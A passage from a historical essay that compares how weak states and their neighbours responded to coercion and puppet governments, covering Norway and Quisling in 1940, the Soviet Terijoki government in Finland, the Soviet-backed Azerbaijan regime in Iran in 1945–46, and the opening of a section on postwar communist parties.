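According to a Norwegian White Paper, which a New Zealand newspaper summarised two weeks later in *German Aggression* (Papers Past), foreign warships entered the Oslo fjord at about midnight and others passed the outer forts at Bergen at two. At five the German envoy, Curt Bräuer, handed his government's demands to the foreign minister, Halvdan Koht. In the *German Ultimatum (Memorandum) to the Norwegian and Danish Governments* (1940), Germany threatened to break any resistance by all possible means and declared that it would not infringe Norway's territory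 or independence "now or in the future". The cabinet quickly refused. Koht reminded Bräuer that Hitler had recently said that a people who submitted without resistance did not deserve to exist. According to Elverum Folk High School, where some of the later events took place, the Germans also said that Denmark had already accepted. Denmark had not yet done so at five, so the claim was false if Bräuer made it then.

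Meanwhile the cruiser *Blücher* was heading up the fjord with troops sent to arrest the king and the government. The old fortress of Oscarsborg hit it with guns and torpedoes, and the ship sank at 6.22. An hour later the royal family, the cabinet and much of parliament left Oslo on a special train, according to the Royal Court of Norway's *World War II*.

Norway's determination then wavered. That evening, parliament named three people to negotiate with the Germans. But during the night a small Norwegian force turned back a German detachment that was chasing the king, and news came that a rival government had appeared in Oslo. According to a press report of the time, also on Papers Past, these two events were decisive in Norway's choice to fight.

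Bräuer met King Haakon VII at Elverum on 10 April. The terms were now worse, because Hitler wanted Vidkun Quisling, the leader of Norway's tiny Nazi party, as prime minister. Koht asked whether a different government friendly to Germany would do, and said the cabinet was willing to resign. Bräuer could compromise on the other ministers but not on Quisling. The king told his cabinet that he would not try to influence its decision, but he would abdicate rather than appoint Quisling. The cabinet backed him, and the next day German planes bombed the village where they had met.

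British, French and Polish troops came to help the Norwegians, and together they retook the northern port of Narvik on 28 May. The Allies then withdrew because they were being defeated in France. The king and cabinet sailed for Britain on 7 June, and the forces left in Norway surrendered three days later.

### Quisling's five days

Quisling met Hitler twice in December 1939. According to the historian Lars Borgersrud's reconstruction in *9 April revised* (2014), Quisling planned to hide German commandos in coal ships in Norwegian harbours. The commandos would seize the king and the ministers, and Quisling would declare a national government and invite the German navy in.

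Historians disagree about whether Hitler intended to use Quisling in April 1940. Magne Skodvin, who long dominated the subject in Norway, thought that a few Nazi officials improvised the coup and presented Hitler with the result. Borgersrud suspects there was a reserve plan to use Quisling, citing a January planning note about replacing a resisting government with willing local figures, and entries in Goebbels's diary. Both agree that Hitler's first choice was to frighten the existing government into cooperating, as in Denmark.

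At 7.32 p.m. on 9 April, with German troops in control of Oslo, Quisling announced on the radio that the government had resigned and that he had taken over (*Den nasjonale regjering har overtatt makten*, 1940). In fact, parliament had just confirmed the existing government in office. Quisling named eight other ministers, called further resistance criminal, and ordered all officials and officers to obey only him.

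Quisling does not seem to have secured his ministers' agreement. At least five of the eight, including the minister of defence, never took office, according to regjeringen.no's *Norwegian Government Ministries 1940*. The cabinet never met. Jacob Worm-Müller, who broadcast from London for the exiled government and loathed Quisling, said in *Riksrådsforhandlingene I* (1941) that the Germans were dismayed to find Quisling could not form an administration, and that on 15 April they cleared his people out of their hotel headquarters within an hour. The Supreme Court, the only lawful state body left in Oslo, appointed a council to run civil affairs in the occupied areas, with German consent. On 24 April Hitler put Josef Terboven, a Nazi party boss from Essen, in charge of the country.

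The German army could put Quisling in the capital and on the radio, but it could not give him ministers, or officers who would obey his order to stop fighting. Presidents Päts and Ulmanis had given the Soviet Union that cooperation, but Norway's leaders had fled Oslo by train. Quisling did become head of a "national government" in 1942, but by then Germany had conquered the whole country, and Terboven still kept the real power. Enough force can keep a puppet government that hardly anyone wants in place, but the occupier then has to do most of the governing itself. In the short run Quisling made things worse for the Germans. Goebbels wrote on 18 April 1940 that without him they would be much further along.

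### Why Norway fought

| | Czech lands, 1939 | Denmark, 1940 | Norway, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of holding out alone | None | None | Poor |
| Could the leaders get away? | No, the president was in Berlin | Only with great difficulty | Yes, by train |
| Outside help | None in prospect | Britain had ruled it out in 1937 | Likely, and soon promised |
| Earlier German assurance | Hitler's pledges at the time of Munich | Non-aggression pact, May 1939 | Assurances in September and October 1939 |
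| Time to answer | Under five hours | Under two hours | Under an hour, then another day |

All three governments had good reason to distrust German promises, so distrust can't explain why they responded differently. Two factors that Michael Allen and Benjamin Fordham found to matter across many disputes can't explain it either. *Why Weak States Refuse Powerful Demands*, a summary of their 2011 article, reports that weak states resist more often when the threat is doubtful or when sovereignty or territory is at stake. In all three cases, sovereignty was at stake and nobody could doubt the threat, because German forces were already crossing the border.

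Phil Haun's argument about excessive demands is more useful here. His *On Death Ground* (2010) examines 116 crises between great powers and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003. Coercion succeeded in a little over half of them. Haun argues that large demands can threaten the survival of the weaker state, its regime or its leader. A target that sees such a threat will probably resist if it has the means.

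Norway's second refusal fits this very well. Parliament was ready to negotiate while Germany offered to leave the government in place, but stopped when Germany demanded a new regime. The first refusal fits less well, because Norway turned down the same promise of survival that Denmark accepted. Hácha yielded even though the survival of his state was plainly at stake, so Haun has to rely on the condition about means. That condition is reasonable, but the explanation depends heavily on it, and it is easy to decide afterwards that those who yielded had no means. Finland refused Soviet demands in 1939 against odds that many outsiders thought hopeless.

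Haun also thinks that great powers can usually overcome distrust, for example by bringing in other powers or exchanging concessions step by step. Germany did neither in 1940, and Denmark gave in anyway. The yield-or-resist condition suggests why. A government with almost no chance of winning expects to lose more than it gains by fighting, so even a nearly worthless promise is enough to make it yield. Assurances should matter most to a government that thinks it has some chance of winning. The Norwegian government thought it had one, and it rejected them.

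Geography mattered, though perhaps less to the decision than to its consequences. The Norwegian cabinet seems to have refused before the *Blücher* sank. But if the ship had reached Oslo, the Germans might have captured the king and ministers that morning, and the refusal could have ended as quickly as the fighting in Copenhagen. Distance also gave the Norwegians time to reconsider and a place from which to fight, while in Denmark General Prior could offer his king only a camp a short drive from the capital.

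Honour clearly moved people in both countries. King Haakon spoke of his duty, and General Prior refused to order the palace guard to cease fire, so one of the king's adjutants had to do it. It is harder to find evidence of concern for reputation in Sechser's sense, which means resisting now to discourage later demands. The closest example is King Christian's question about foreign opinion, which concerned Denmark's good name more than its power to deter anyone.

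The evidence is strongest for the hope of rescue, because in Norway that hope rose and then collapsed within ten weeks. By 14 April the government was citing the Allies' promise of military help as a reason for confidence. On 13 June, with the Allies gone and German troops about to enter Paris, the Germans in Oslo demanded that parliament depose the king and the exiled cabinet. In return they offered a Norwegian council of state and Terboven's withdrawal, and they threatened to send all men of military age to Germany if parliament refused. Many politicians gave way, and parliament's presidents asked the king to abdicate. Even Worm-Müller called most of them honourable men who wanted to spare the country and believed that the Germans would keep their word. The king, safe in London, refused. The loss of hope was not the only change, since those who gave way were by then living under occupation,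 but it is hard to believe that Norwegians cared much less about honour in June than they had in April.

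## The Terijoki government in Finland, 1939–1940

Finland rejected Soviet demands in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. The next day, Moscow announced that Finland had a new government. Otto Kuusinen, a Finnish communist and Comintern secretary who had lived in Soviet exile since 1918, headed it but never reached Helsinki.

### The talks in Moscow

On 5 October, a week after Estonia had agreed to Soviet bases, the Soviet government invited Finland to discuss "concrete political questions". Stalin attended the talks himself. According to *Stalin's Finland Fiasco* (Keyes, 1985), he wanted a naval base on the Hanko peninsula, four islands in the Gulf of Finland, the Finnish tip of a peninsula near Murmansk, and a border 70 kilometres from Leningrad instead of 32. In exchange he offered twice as much land in Soviet Karelia. Finland would have lost its main fortifications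 under the new border.

Finnish leaders feared that these demands would lead to others, which fits the explanations of resistance given by Sechser and by Cebul and colleagues. But Rentola (1998), in *The Finnish Communists and the Winter War*, gives a simpler main reason, which is that the government did not seriously believe an attack was imminent. Marshal Mannerheim, the commander-in-chief, was more pessimistic and would have made concessions. Rentola later told Moore, in *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola*, that the Finns expected an ultimatum first and doubted that anyone would attack in the middle of winter. Hácha had known what hour the Germans would march, but the Finns had no such warning, so Soviet strength put less pressure on them than it might have.

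Stalin called Kuusinen to his office on 10 November, three days before the talks ended. The Leningrad military district soon began forming a division of ethnic Finns and Karelians.

On 26 November seven shells hit a Soviet position near the border village of Mainila. The Soviet government blamed the Finns, who investigated and found that the shots had come from Soviet territory. Many Soviet citizens also doubted the official account. *Stalinism and the Soviet-Finnish War of 1939-40* (Spencer, 2015) describes a secret-police report from Moscow with twelve favourable comments on it and fifteen hostile ones. Andrei Zhdanov, the party leader in Leningrad, removed the mention of casualties at Mainila from the final message to the troops before the invasion.

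### The new government's programme and army

Kuusinen's government was supposedly formed at Terijoki, a border village that the Red Army had captured on the first day. The Soviet news agency said it had picked up the government's declaration by radio and translated it from Finnish. Keyes quotes a Western correspondent in Moscow who pointed out that Terijoki had no radio station that could have broadcast it. The Presidential Library lists drafts of the declaration and of the treaty that followed among papers in Russia's foreign-policy archive.

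A new cabinet under Risto Ryti took office in Helsinki on the same day, partly to signal that Finland wanted peace. An agency report in the Ashburton Guardian, *The "Red" Policy* (1939), explained to confused readers that there were now two Finnish governments. Moscow used the coincidence to claim that the old government had resigned and Kuusinen's had replaced it.

Red Star Publishers have reprinted the declaration and the treaty from a pro-Soviet pamphlet of 1939. The programme was fairly moderate. Kuusinen promised state control of large banks and factories, land for poor farmers, an end to unemployment, and an eight-hour day, which Finland had adopted in 1917. He said the new republic would not be "of the Soviet type", and he would bring other parties into the government in Helsinki and hold elections.

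On 2 December he signed a treaty with Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet head of government and foreign minister. It gave Moscow the Hanko base, the islands and 3,970 square kilometres near Leningrad. In return, Finland was to receive 70,000 square kilometres of Soviet Karelia, more than seventeen times the area it gave up near Leningrad. Stalin had offered the real government only twice as much land as he asked for. Many Finnish nationalists had dreamed of uniting Karelia with Finland, so the treaty was a serious attempt to win support, but it had little effect on people whose cities Soviet planes were bombing.

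The government also announced a "First Finnish Army Corps", which was to raise its flag over the presidential palace in Helsinki. The division of Finns and Karelians became this people's army. According to Keyes, its few troops joined the fighting on 25 February, less than three weeks before the peace. Kuusinen appealed to Finnish soldiers to rebel, but when a handful of communists crossed the lines, the Soviets arrested them and shot some as spies.

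The government itself achieved little more. Rentola found that the Comintern had only five Finns available as ministers, because Stalin's police had shot every well-known Finnish communist leader in the Soviet Union except Kuusinen. The cabinet's minutes fill five ceremonial sheets. Molotov authorised a payment of three million roubles. Kuusinen spent the war producing propaganda with Zhdanov, which Spencer finds failed with the Finns. Spencer also finds that the Soviet press soon lost interest in the government, though Keyes quotes Soviet newspapers still praising it in March.

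The Terijoki government was more useful in diplomacy. Molotov said in a telegram, published with the League of Nations (1939) report on the dispute, that the Soviet Union was "not in a state of war with Finland" because it had a friendship treaty with Kuusinen's government. Moscow also rejected Helsinki's offer of new talks because it recognised only that government. The League expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December.

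That refusal made coercion impossible. Ryti's cabinet was ready to make concessions, but it could not save itself by yielding to a power that did not recognize it as a government. In terms of the yield-or-resist condition, it could now keep almost nothing by giving in. Rentola similarly argues that the dispute had been about bases and borders before the invasion and was now about independence.

### Why no fifth column appeared

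Moscow had some reason to expect a fifth column in Finland, meaning a group inside the country that would help an invader. Communism was strong among industrial workers and the rural poor of the north. The left had lost a bloody civil war in 1918, and many of the defeated Reds had fled to Soviet Russia. Rentola used Finnish police files and the Comintern's archives to find out why the Reds' sympathisers in Finland did so little in 1939, and he traces their inaction to two events in 1937.

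One was Stalin's terror, which destroyed the Finnish party's leadership in Moscow and the community of Finnish exiles. Many Finnish communists, perhaps most, had relatives or friends across the border. Letters from them stopped in 1937. After that, the only news came from refugees who managed to get back, and their stories were horrifying.

The Agrarians and the Social Democrats formed a coalition, the first government to unite enemies from the civil war. Trade unions recovered and social reforms began. The Communist Party remained illegal, but its supporters came to see themselves as the left wing of the government's camp. They even supported rearmament, because they thought only Nazi Germany would attack.

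After the Soviet pact with Germany, Kuusinen told his contacts in Finland to drop their anti-fascism and turn against the Social Democrats. Moscow had let him resume contact with them only on 28 September, two months before the invasion. Mauri Ryömä, a doctor who led the left-wing intellectuals in Helsinki, followed only part of the new line. Rentola describes him as a politician who had to be convinced rather than a party official trained to obey.

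On 16 October the police arrested 272 leading communists and were surprised to find no organised plan to obstruct the government. Police in Kuopio, a town once known as the "Moscow of Finland", reported that even communists wanted to defend the country or were at least loyal to the government. One man who had trained as an officer in the Red Army said he would gladly take up a rifle for Finland. People under arrest have good reason to sound loyal, and some of the detainees remained openly pro-Soviet. But the Social Democratic ministers insisted on releasing the detainees, most went home after three days, and they caused no trouble when the war came. Rentola thinks the releases also helped, by showing communists that Finland still had civil rights worth defending.

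During the Winter War, the police arrested 199 people for political reasons, all for past activities or things they had said. They arrested no civilians for trying to obstruct the war effort. When Finland fought alongside Nazi Germany from 1941 to 1944, the police arrested hundreds of communists for sabotage and similar acts. Finnish communists were clearly capable of sabotage, but in 1939 most of them didn't want to commit it. The comparison is imperfect because by 1941 the Soviets were welcoming Finnish deserters and training them as saboteurs.

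There are also signs that more help might have appeared if the Red Army had done better. Small groups of young communists in Kemi, in Tampere and near Helsinki were somewhat prepared for guerrilla action, but they had no weapons or contacts, doubted that such action was right, and lost heart as the invasion stalled. Political prisoners at Riihimäki planned to mutiny when Soviet troops approached, but the troops never got close.

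### What Tuominen told Moscow

The Finnish Communist Party's secret organisation had lapsed, but on 26 October the party's general secretary, Arvo Tuominen, who lived in Stockholm, reported to Kuusinen that it was in place and that discontented Finnish soldiers were running away. The Comintern had the report translated for its own leaders and the Soviet leadership. Rentola suspects that Tuominen was counting on a negotiated settlement, after which nobody would have tested his claims.

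Soviet intelligence was in no position to correct Stalin. Its new chiefs in Helsinki arrived only in mid-November, because Moscow had recalled and shot their predecessors. Intelligence officers were also safer reporting what they thought Stalin wanted.

In November Moscow ordered Tuominen to come at once for an important task. Keyes writes that a courier told Tuominen he was to be prime minister, with Kuusinen as president, and that he refused and urged the party in Finland to do the same. Rentola confirms that he refused to go, but says he gave poor health as his reason and did not yet break with Moscow. When the war began, Tuominen helped organise Swedish communists in support of the Red Army's plan to cut Finland in two. He made his final break only in May 1940, though his memoirs give an earlier date. His refusal deprived the puppet government of a well-known name, but it can't explain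 the communists' loyalty, because the police had already recorded it in October.

### Back to the real government

The Soviets expected to win within days, but by the end of December the Finns had stopped them on the Karelian Isthmus, the strip of land between Leningrad and Finland's second city, Viipuri. The Red Army then doubled its forces at the Finnish front, while the first peace contacts began in Stockholm. *Peace negotiations*, a page on the Finnish war history website talvisota.fi, dates these contacts from 10 January, when the left-wing writer Hella Wuolijoki began meeting the Soviet ambassador there with permission from Väinö Tanner, the Social Democratic leader and foreign minister. On 29 January Moscow told Sweden that it was willing in principle to make an agreement with the government in Helsinki.

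Rentola attributes this change to fear that Britain and France would intervene. The website's account also describes this as likely, but notes that no first-hand records of the Soviet decision exist. Preparatory attacks for a major offensive began only three days later, so Moscow may have wanted a political way out in case the offensive took too long.

The offensive broke through the Finnish line in February. On 5 March Molotov warned the Finns that if they refused his terms, the Soviet Union would sign a final treaty with Kuusinen. Four days later Finnish commanders reported that they could hold the isthmus for some days, or a few weeks at best. Under the peace treaty, dated 12 March, Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory, including Viipuri, but kept its government and independence. Keyes gives later estimates of about 127,000 Soviet and 27,000 Finnish soldiers dead or missing.

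It is unclear exactly when Kuusinen's government came to an end:

- *12 March.* This is the date of the treaty. In a speech on 29 March, Molotov (1940) linked the government's decision to dissolve itself with the treaty, but he gave no day.
- *Before the peace.* This comes from *Hostile to Russia*, a newspaper summary of the same speech. The published English text doesn't put the dissolution that early.
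- *By 18 March.* Keyes, citing the historian David Dallin, writes that Molotov announced the dissolution at a meeting that day.
- *April.* talvisota.fi's *Politics of the Winter War* gives this month without citing a document, and it conflicts with Molotov's speech.

Spencer found that after the peace of 12 March, people in Leningrad were asking why Moscow had made peace without ending the People's Government. So the government probably lost its purpose that day, and Moscow announced its end later that month.

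### How close the plan came

Subversion may have failed because the Finns were united against it, and Rentola's evidence strongly supports this reading. Keyes agrees that Kuusinen had almost no support, but he calls the puppet government "a very near miss". He thinks that a Soviet military victory would have put Kuusinen in power whatever the Finns thought of him, and that Stalin stopped on the verge of victory only because a British and French expedition was about to sail.

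Keyes is probably right about what a Soviet victory could have done. Five exiles could not have run Finland alone, but Soviet officials could have done most of the governing, as Terboven did for Quisling in Norway. Soviet troops kept János Kádár in power in Hungary after 1956.

It is less certain that Stalin still intended to install Kuusinen. Moscow agreed in principle to deal with Helsinki before its offensive broke through, and it kept negotiating while its army advanced. Its threat in March to sign with Kuusinen may have been meant only to make Helsinki accept its terms, which gave Moscow far more Finnish land than Kuusinen had given. Friendly articles about him in the Soviet press don't settle the matter, since Moscow would have wanted them even if it was bluffing.

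Unity gave the Finnish army willing soldiers and a quiet home front, and the army held out long enough for Stalin to start worrying about Britain and France. Unity alone would not have been enough, since the Danes had hardly any sympathy for their own Nazis and Germany still took Denmark in a morning. The Soviet Union had overwhelming force and won the Winter War, but it failed to change who ruled Finland. Rentola thinks that how hard the war was for the Soviet Union also helps explain why Moscow treated Finland fairly moderately after 1944.

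## The Soviet-backed government in Iranian Azerbaijan, 1945–1946

Kuusinen's government at Terijoki had the support of the Soviet army but almost no following in Finland. Six years later, the Soviet army supported a government in north-western Iran that also had a good deal of local support. The troops withdrew in the spring of 1946 while the government was still in place, so we can compare how the same movement fared with and without them.

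Azerbaijan is the name of a region in Iran and of the former Soviet republic across the Aras river, and many people on both banks speak Azerbaijani Turkish. Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran in August 1941, partly to open a supply route to Russia, and Soviet troops occupied the north. A treaty of January 1942 required both powers to leave within six months of the end of the war, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Azarbaijan v. History from 1941 to 1947*. The deadline was 2 March 1946.

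### Moscow's orders

The best evidence on how the movement began comes from the Communist Party's archive in Baku, the capital of Soviet Azerbaijan. Hasanli, in *Iranian Azerbaijan in the Former Soviet Archives*, counts nearly 200 folders there on the subject. Many of the files in Moscow are still closed, so the available papers are better evidence of what the organisers did than of what Stalin was thinking.

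The Cold War International History Project's *New Evidence on the Iran Crisis 1945-46* prints three of these documents from the summer of 1945. In December 1944, Iran's parliament, the Majlis, had forbidden ministers to negotiate oil concessions with foreigners. In the earliest document, dated 21 June, Stalin ordered oil-drilling teams into northern Iran anyway, as a "hydrogeological detachment" on the staff of the Soviet troops there.

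On 6 July the Politburo, the party's highest body, ordered Mir Bagirov, the party leader in Soviet Azerbaijan, to prepare an autonomous Azerbaijani district within Iran. He was to organise:

- an Azerbaijan Democratic Party, built from the local branch of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party;
- "combat groups" armed with foreign-made weapons;
- three newspapers and an illustrated magazine, with Soviet presses and paper and a total print run of at least 30,000;
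- a parallel movement among the Kurds;
- a campaign for the coming Majlis elections, with a fund of one million foreign-currency roubles to pay for it and for the movement.

Instructions of 14 July explained how to make all this look local. Soviet agents would bring Jafar Pishevari, a veteran communist journalist, to Baku for talks. A committee in Tabriz, the regional capital, would then publish an appeal for a new party, and groups in other towns would support it in the press. The Tudeh branches were to discuss the appeal and decide to dissolve themselves, because the instructions did not allow them to just change their name. The organisers were to recruit merchants, landowners and clergy, and to break up any electoral commissions "unsuitable for us".

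The party announced itself on 3 September with a twelve-point manifesto, according to Opars. The manifesto called for local self-government, land reform and schools that taught in Azerbaijani Turkish. All three were among the slogans the Politburo had approved in July.

The Soviets then sent agents and weapons. In October, Bagirov and Ivan Maslennikov, the commander of the Baku military district, told Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, that they had picked 21 security officers able to "liquidate" people who got in the movement's way, and 75 guerrillas to help them (*Message from Bagirov and Maslennikov to Beria on Arming the Autonomous Movement*, 1945). The officers would pose as deputies to the Soviet army's town commandants, and the guerrillas as privates in the commandants' offices.

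Yemel'yanov (1946), in *Memo on the Amount of Weapons Sent to Iranian Azerbaijan*, lists 11,516 rifles, 350 light machine guns, 2,000 grenades and more than 2.6 million rifle cartridges sent between October and January. The rifles were Iranian models. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, the British captured the Tehran arsenal in 1941 and later gave its weapons to the Soviets, after recording the serial numbers. Almost every rifle the Iranian army eventually collected from the militia in Tabriz was on the British list.

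### The takeover

In November 1945 partisans began disarming gendarmes, the rural police, and seizing the roads. The British military attaché estimated that Iran had about 4,000 effective soldiers in the region and the Soviet Union at least 30,000 (*Coll 28/97 ‘Persia. Diaries. Tehran Intelligence Summaries’*, Qatar Digital Library, 1945). Soviet officers confined some Iranian garrisons to barracks. Wherever Iranian troops acted against the rebels, the local Soviet commandant sent the troops back and freed their prisoners.

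Tehran sent two battalions and a company of gendarmes as reinforcements. On 20 November the Soviet brigade commander at Qazvin, on the road from Tehran to Tabriz, refused to let them pass (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Telegram from Baku to Moscow, 'The Situation in Iranian Azerbaijan'*, 1945). *The Ambassador in Iran (Murray) to the Secretary of State* (Murray, 1945) reports that an officer the American embassy sent to check found the Iranian column halted outside the town, with two Soviet armoured cars and a small infantry detachment guarding the way in. This small force could turn back the column because everyone knew how many troops stood behind it.

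In its reply to Britain, the Soviet government said that more Iranian troops might cause bloodshed and force the Soviet Union to send more troops of its own, according to Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin's summary to Parliament (Hansard, 1945). Meanwhile, the Soviet embassy in Tehran denied interfering at all.

A congress in Tabriz demanded autonomy within Iran on 21 November. Moscow even decided who should receive the congress's declaration, and Bagirov and Maslennikov (1945) reported that their people had corrected the newspapers to match. By 10 December the Democrats held Tabriz, and two days later they announced an autonomous government with Pishevari as premier. The takeover was not quite bloodless, since a fight over one gendarmerie post killed three partisans and seven gendarmes. The Democrats also took over only a region rather than a whole state.

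### Pishevari's government and the Kurds

The movement also had local causes. Reza Shah, who ruled Iran until 1941, had centralised the country and neglected Azerbaijan, and many people there resented Tehran's corruption and its discrimination against the region. Louise Fawcett's 1992 book on the crisis stresses these local conditions, and the reviewer for MERIP calls this emphasis a welcome departure from earlier accounts.

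In office, Pishevari played down class conflict and concentrated on the quarrel with Tehran. His government nationalised the larger banks, began work on the roads and set up workers' pensions. According to the Azerbaijani Presidential Library's *Pages from history*, a law of 6 January 1946 made Azerbaijani the official language and the language of schools, and allowed other minorities to be taught in their own languages. The same admiring account says that peasants received more than half a million hectares of land. Encyclopaedia Iranica describes the land reform more modestly, as the confiscation of land from non-Azerbaijani owners in 687 of more than 7,000 villages. Khandagh judges in *Geopolitical analysis of Azerbaijan local government reforms (in 1945-46)* that the government introduced more reforms in one year than the region had seen in the previous twenty.

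Public support for the government is hard to measure. Bagirov and Maslennikov reported that more than 20,000 people attended a rally in Tabriz in November, and up to 15,000 in the much smaller town of Ahar, but they were reporting on their own work. The reforms, or at least the intentions behind them, were popular. A bad harvest then forced Pishevari to take more from farmers and landlords than the old system had. Even people friendly to his government complained about how he used his police force, which was modelled on the Soviet one.

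The Kurds to the west set up their own government at Mahabad. In September 1945 a Soviet commander had taken a group of Kurdish chiefs to Baku, where the premier of Soviet Azerbaijan told them to pursue their goals within Azerbaijani autonomy and to call themselves the Democratic Party of Kurdistan. They adopted the name, but on 15 December Qazi Mohammad, a hereditary judge and religious leader, proclaimed a separate Kurdish republic. Bagirov had promised the Kurds full support, and the Soviets supplied equipment and training, according to RFE/RL. Kurdish chiefs had reason to welcome this because Tehran had been trying to break up the tribes.

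### The troops leave

Iran complained to the United Nations about Soviet interference on 19 January 1946. Its new prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, then went to Moscow to negotiate. Stalin cited a clause in a 1921 treaty as grounds for keeping troops in Iran. Qavam had been in the government in 1921. According to a record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he replied that the Soviet ambassador at the time had explained in writing that the clause applied only to threats from a third country.

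American troops had left in December and the British left by the deadline of 2 March, but the Soviets stayed. Over the next three weeks, at least 200 more tanks and 3,500 trucks reached Tabriz, and some of these forces moved south towards Qazvin. Iran appealed to the Security Council again.

The two governments announced an agreement on 4 April. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memo from a Telegraph Report of Ashurov from Tehran* (1946) gives the terms. Soviet troops would leave within six weeks of 24 March. Qavam would submit a treaty on a joint Soviet-Iranian oil company to the next Majlis. Azerbaijan was an internal matter, which Tehran would settle peacefully with the people there.

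The UN Security Council's *Resolution of 8 May 1946* (1946) kept the question open and gave Iran more time to find out whether all Soviet troops had left, because Iranian officials could not yet say. The Soviet delegate stayed away from the vote.

On the same day Stalin cabled a letter for Pishevari to his ambassador in Tehran. The ambassador was to read it aloud but not hand it over, and to pretend that he had no instructions to do so. Pishevari had evidently complained that Moscow had first praised him to the skies and then thrown him into the abyss. In *Letter, I. V. Stalin to Cde. Pishevari*, Stalin (1946) replied that Pishevari was wrong to imitate Lenin, because Iran had no revolutionary crisis and was not losing a war. Stalin wrote that Pishevari could have counted on success if Soviet troops had stayed, but that they had to leave because the British and Americans were using the Soviet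 presence to justify keeping their own troops in countries such as Egypt, Greece and China. He told Pishevari to support Qavam against the pro-British politicians in Tehran and accept what concessions he could get. He also explained that a movement has to demand more than it expects to get, so that the government feels threatened and gives something up.

### The collapse

Pishevari's government lasted seven months after the Soviet army left. It bargained for most of that time, and its position got steadily worse. In a letter to Moscow, its leaders listed their concessions. They had turned their parliament into a provincial council, dissolved their government, accepted a governor-general and senior officials approved by Tehran, and handed over the district of Zanjan. They had made 4,000 militiamen into gendarmes and sent the rest home.

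Bagirov forwarded this letter on 2 December in *Message from Bagirov to Stalin with Reply of the Azerbaijani Democrats* (1946). By the leaders' count, 37,000 government troops with artillery and aircraft were around Azerbaijan and in Kurdistan, while their own side had four cannon and no shells. They asked for weapons, made the pledge "die, but do not retreat", and said that volunteers were coming forward faster than they could arm them. Bagirov recommended sending help for defence only.

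Qavam said he needed troops in Azerbaijan to keep order during the Majlis elections. The troops began to move in on 9 December, despite Soviet threats. By 13 December they were in Tabriz and Pishevari had fled to Baku. Mahabad surrendered two days later. Several hundred rebels died, and bodies hung from gibbets in the public squares for months afterwards.

The oil company was never formed. The new Majlis finally voted on the agreement in October 1947 and rejected it by 102 votes to 2.

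### Why Stalin withdrew

The best-known explanation for the Soviet withdrawal is an American threat. From 1952 onwards, Harry Truman said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum. Thorpe (1978) argues in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis* that Truman invented the ultimatum and that scholars repeated the story. The historian Touraj Atabaki reached the same conclusion from American archives, according to the article *Azerbaijan Democratic Party*.

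The evidence of diplomatic pressure is much better. The United States firmly supported Iran at the United Nations, and Stalin gave the embarrassment of keeping troops abroad as his main reason for withdrawing them in his letter. But he was writing to a client he had just let down, and would have wanted a reason that sounded revolutionary.

Others give Qavam more of the credit for the Soviet withdrawal. While in Moscow, he wrote that he hoped to settle the oil question to both sides' satisfaction once they had resolved the issues of Azerbaijan and the troops. This gave Stalin an incentive to withdraw. After reading Fawcett's book, the MERIP reviewer thought Qavam's manoeuvring mattered more than American brinkmanship.

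Mammadov argues that Stalin cared more about an oil concession than about Azerbaijani self-rule. Stalin's letter to Pishevari doesn't mention oil, but he was unlikely to tell Pishevari that he had traded him for a concession. The order to prospect for oil came two weeks before the order to organise separatists, and in April Stalin accepted a text that called Azerbaijan an internal Iranian matter. Only a newly elected Majlis could ratify the oil agreement, which would also help explain why Stalin let Iranian troops enter Azerbaijan that December.

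These explanations are compatible, since diplomatic pressure made staying less attractive to the Soviets and Qavam offered them a reward for leaving. The tanks that arrived in March suggest that Stalin had not yet decided to withdraw, although he may have sent them only to frighten Qavam. Fawcett (2014), in *Revisiting the Iranian Crisis of 1946*, still thought the main actors' motives needed more study.

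Whatever his reasons, Stalin made a poor bargain. He had to withdraw his troops before Qavam had to deliver the concession, so they would not be there to enforce the deal. A Soviet official named Kuliyev warned that Qavam's good will guaranteed nothing, and that the Soviet Union would not get its concession without supporters in the Majlis.

### What else changed in 1946

The party, its leader and most of its programme were the same in December 1946 as they had been a year earlier. Soviet troops had stopped the Iranian army at Qazvin in 1945, but nobody stopped it in 1946. This strongly supports the view that military force decided the outcome. The movement's popularity strengthens the case, because a government with some achievements and a following still fell within days. The speed of the collapse doesn't prove that the government lacked supporters, since unarmed people could do little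 against 37,000 soldiers.

The troops' departure was one of several changes. Moscow had also stopped supplying weapons on the scale of the first winter, though it could have continued. Yemel'yanov's memo of February 1946 listed another 5,171 rifles and nearly four million cartridges as available. With those and some shells, Pishevari might have held out longer, or at least made Qavam hesitate. Moscow had also pressed Pishevari to make compromises, through which he lost territory and much of his militia. He had probably lost supporters over the harvest and the police. Tehran was stronger because it could now arm his opponents inside Azerbaijan and had American backing if the Soviets made trouble at the Security Council.

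Most of these changes followed from Stalin's decision to settle with Qavam, so the effect of losing the Soviet troops can't be separated from the effect of losing Moscow's support in general. The Red Army was also just across the Aras and could have returned. Qavam must have known this when he sent his soldiers north, and evidently judged that Stalin would not send it back.

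## Communist parties without Soviet occupation: Italy, France and Finland, 1944–1948

In Iran the Soviet army helped its allies into power and then left. It never reached Italy or France, and in Finland it had only a naval base. After the war, all three countries had large communist parties in government, and in Italy and France their supporters had hidden thousands of weapons. None of the parties took control of the state. If subversion can take over a state without an army behind it, these countries were promising places for it, so it matters whether the communists tried and failed or never seriously tried.

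### How strong the parties were

The Italian Communist Party had over two million members in 1948. According to Behan's *Going Further*, an account written from the radical left, it also had about two-thirds of the vote inside a trade union movement of more than six million. The French party claimed about 800,000 members in 1946 and dominated the main union federation, the CGT. The Finnish party was illegal until the armistice with the Soviet Union in September 1944. It fought elections in an alliance with left-wing socialists, so the Finnish figures below are for the whole alliance.

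| Election | Communists | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| France, November 1946 | 28%, the largest party | Popular Republicans 26%, Socialists 18% |
| Italy, June 1946 | 19% | Christian Democrats 35%, Socialists 21% |
| Italy, April 1948 | 31%, on a joint list with the Socialists | Christian Democrats 48.5%, Social Democrats 7% |
| Finland, March 1945 | 23.5%, 49 of 200 seats | Social Democrats 25%, 50 seats; Agrarians 21%, 49 seats |
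| Finland, July 1948 | 20%, 38 seats | Social Democrats 26%, 54 seats; Agrarians 24%, 56 seats |

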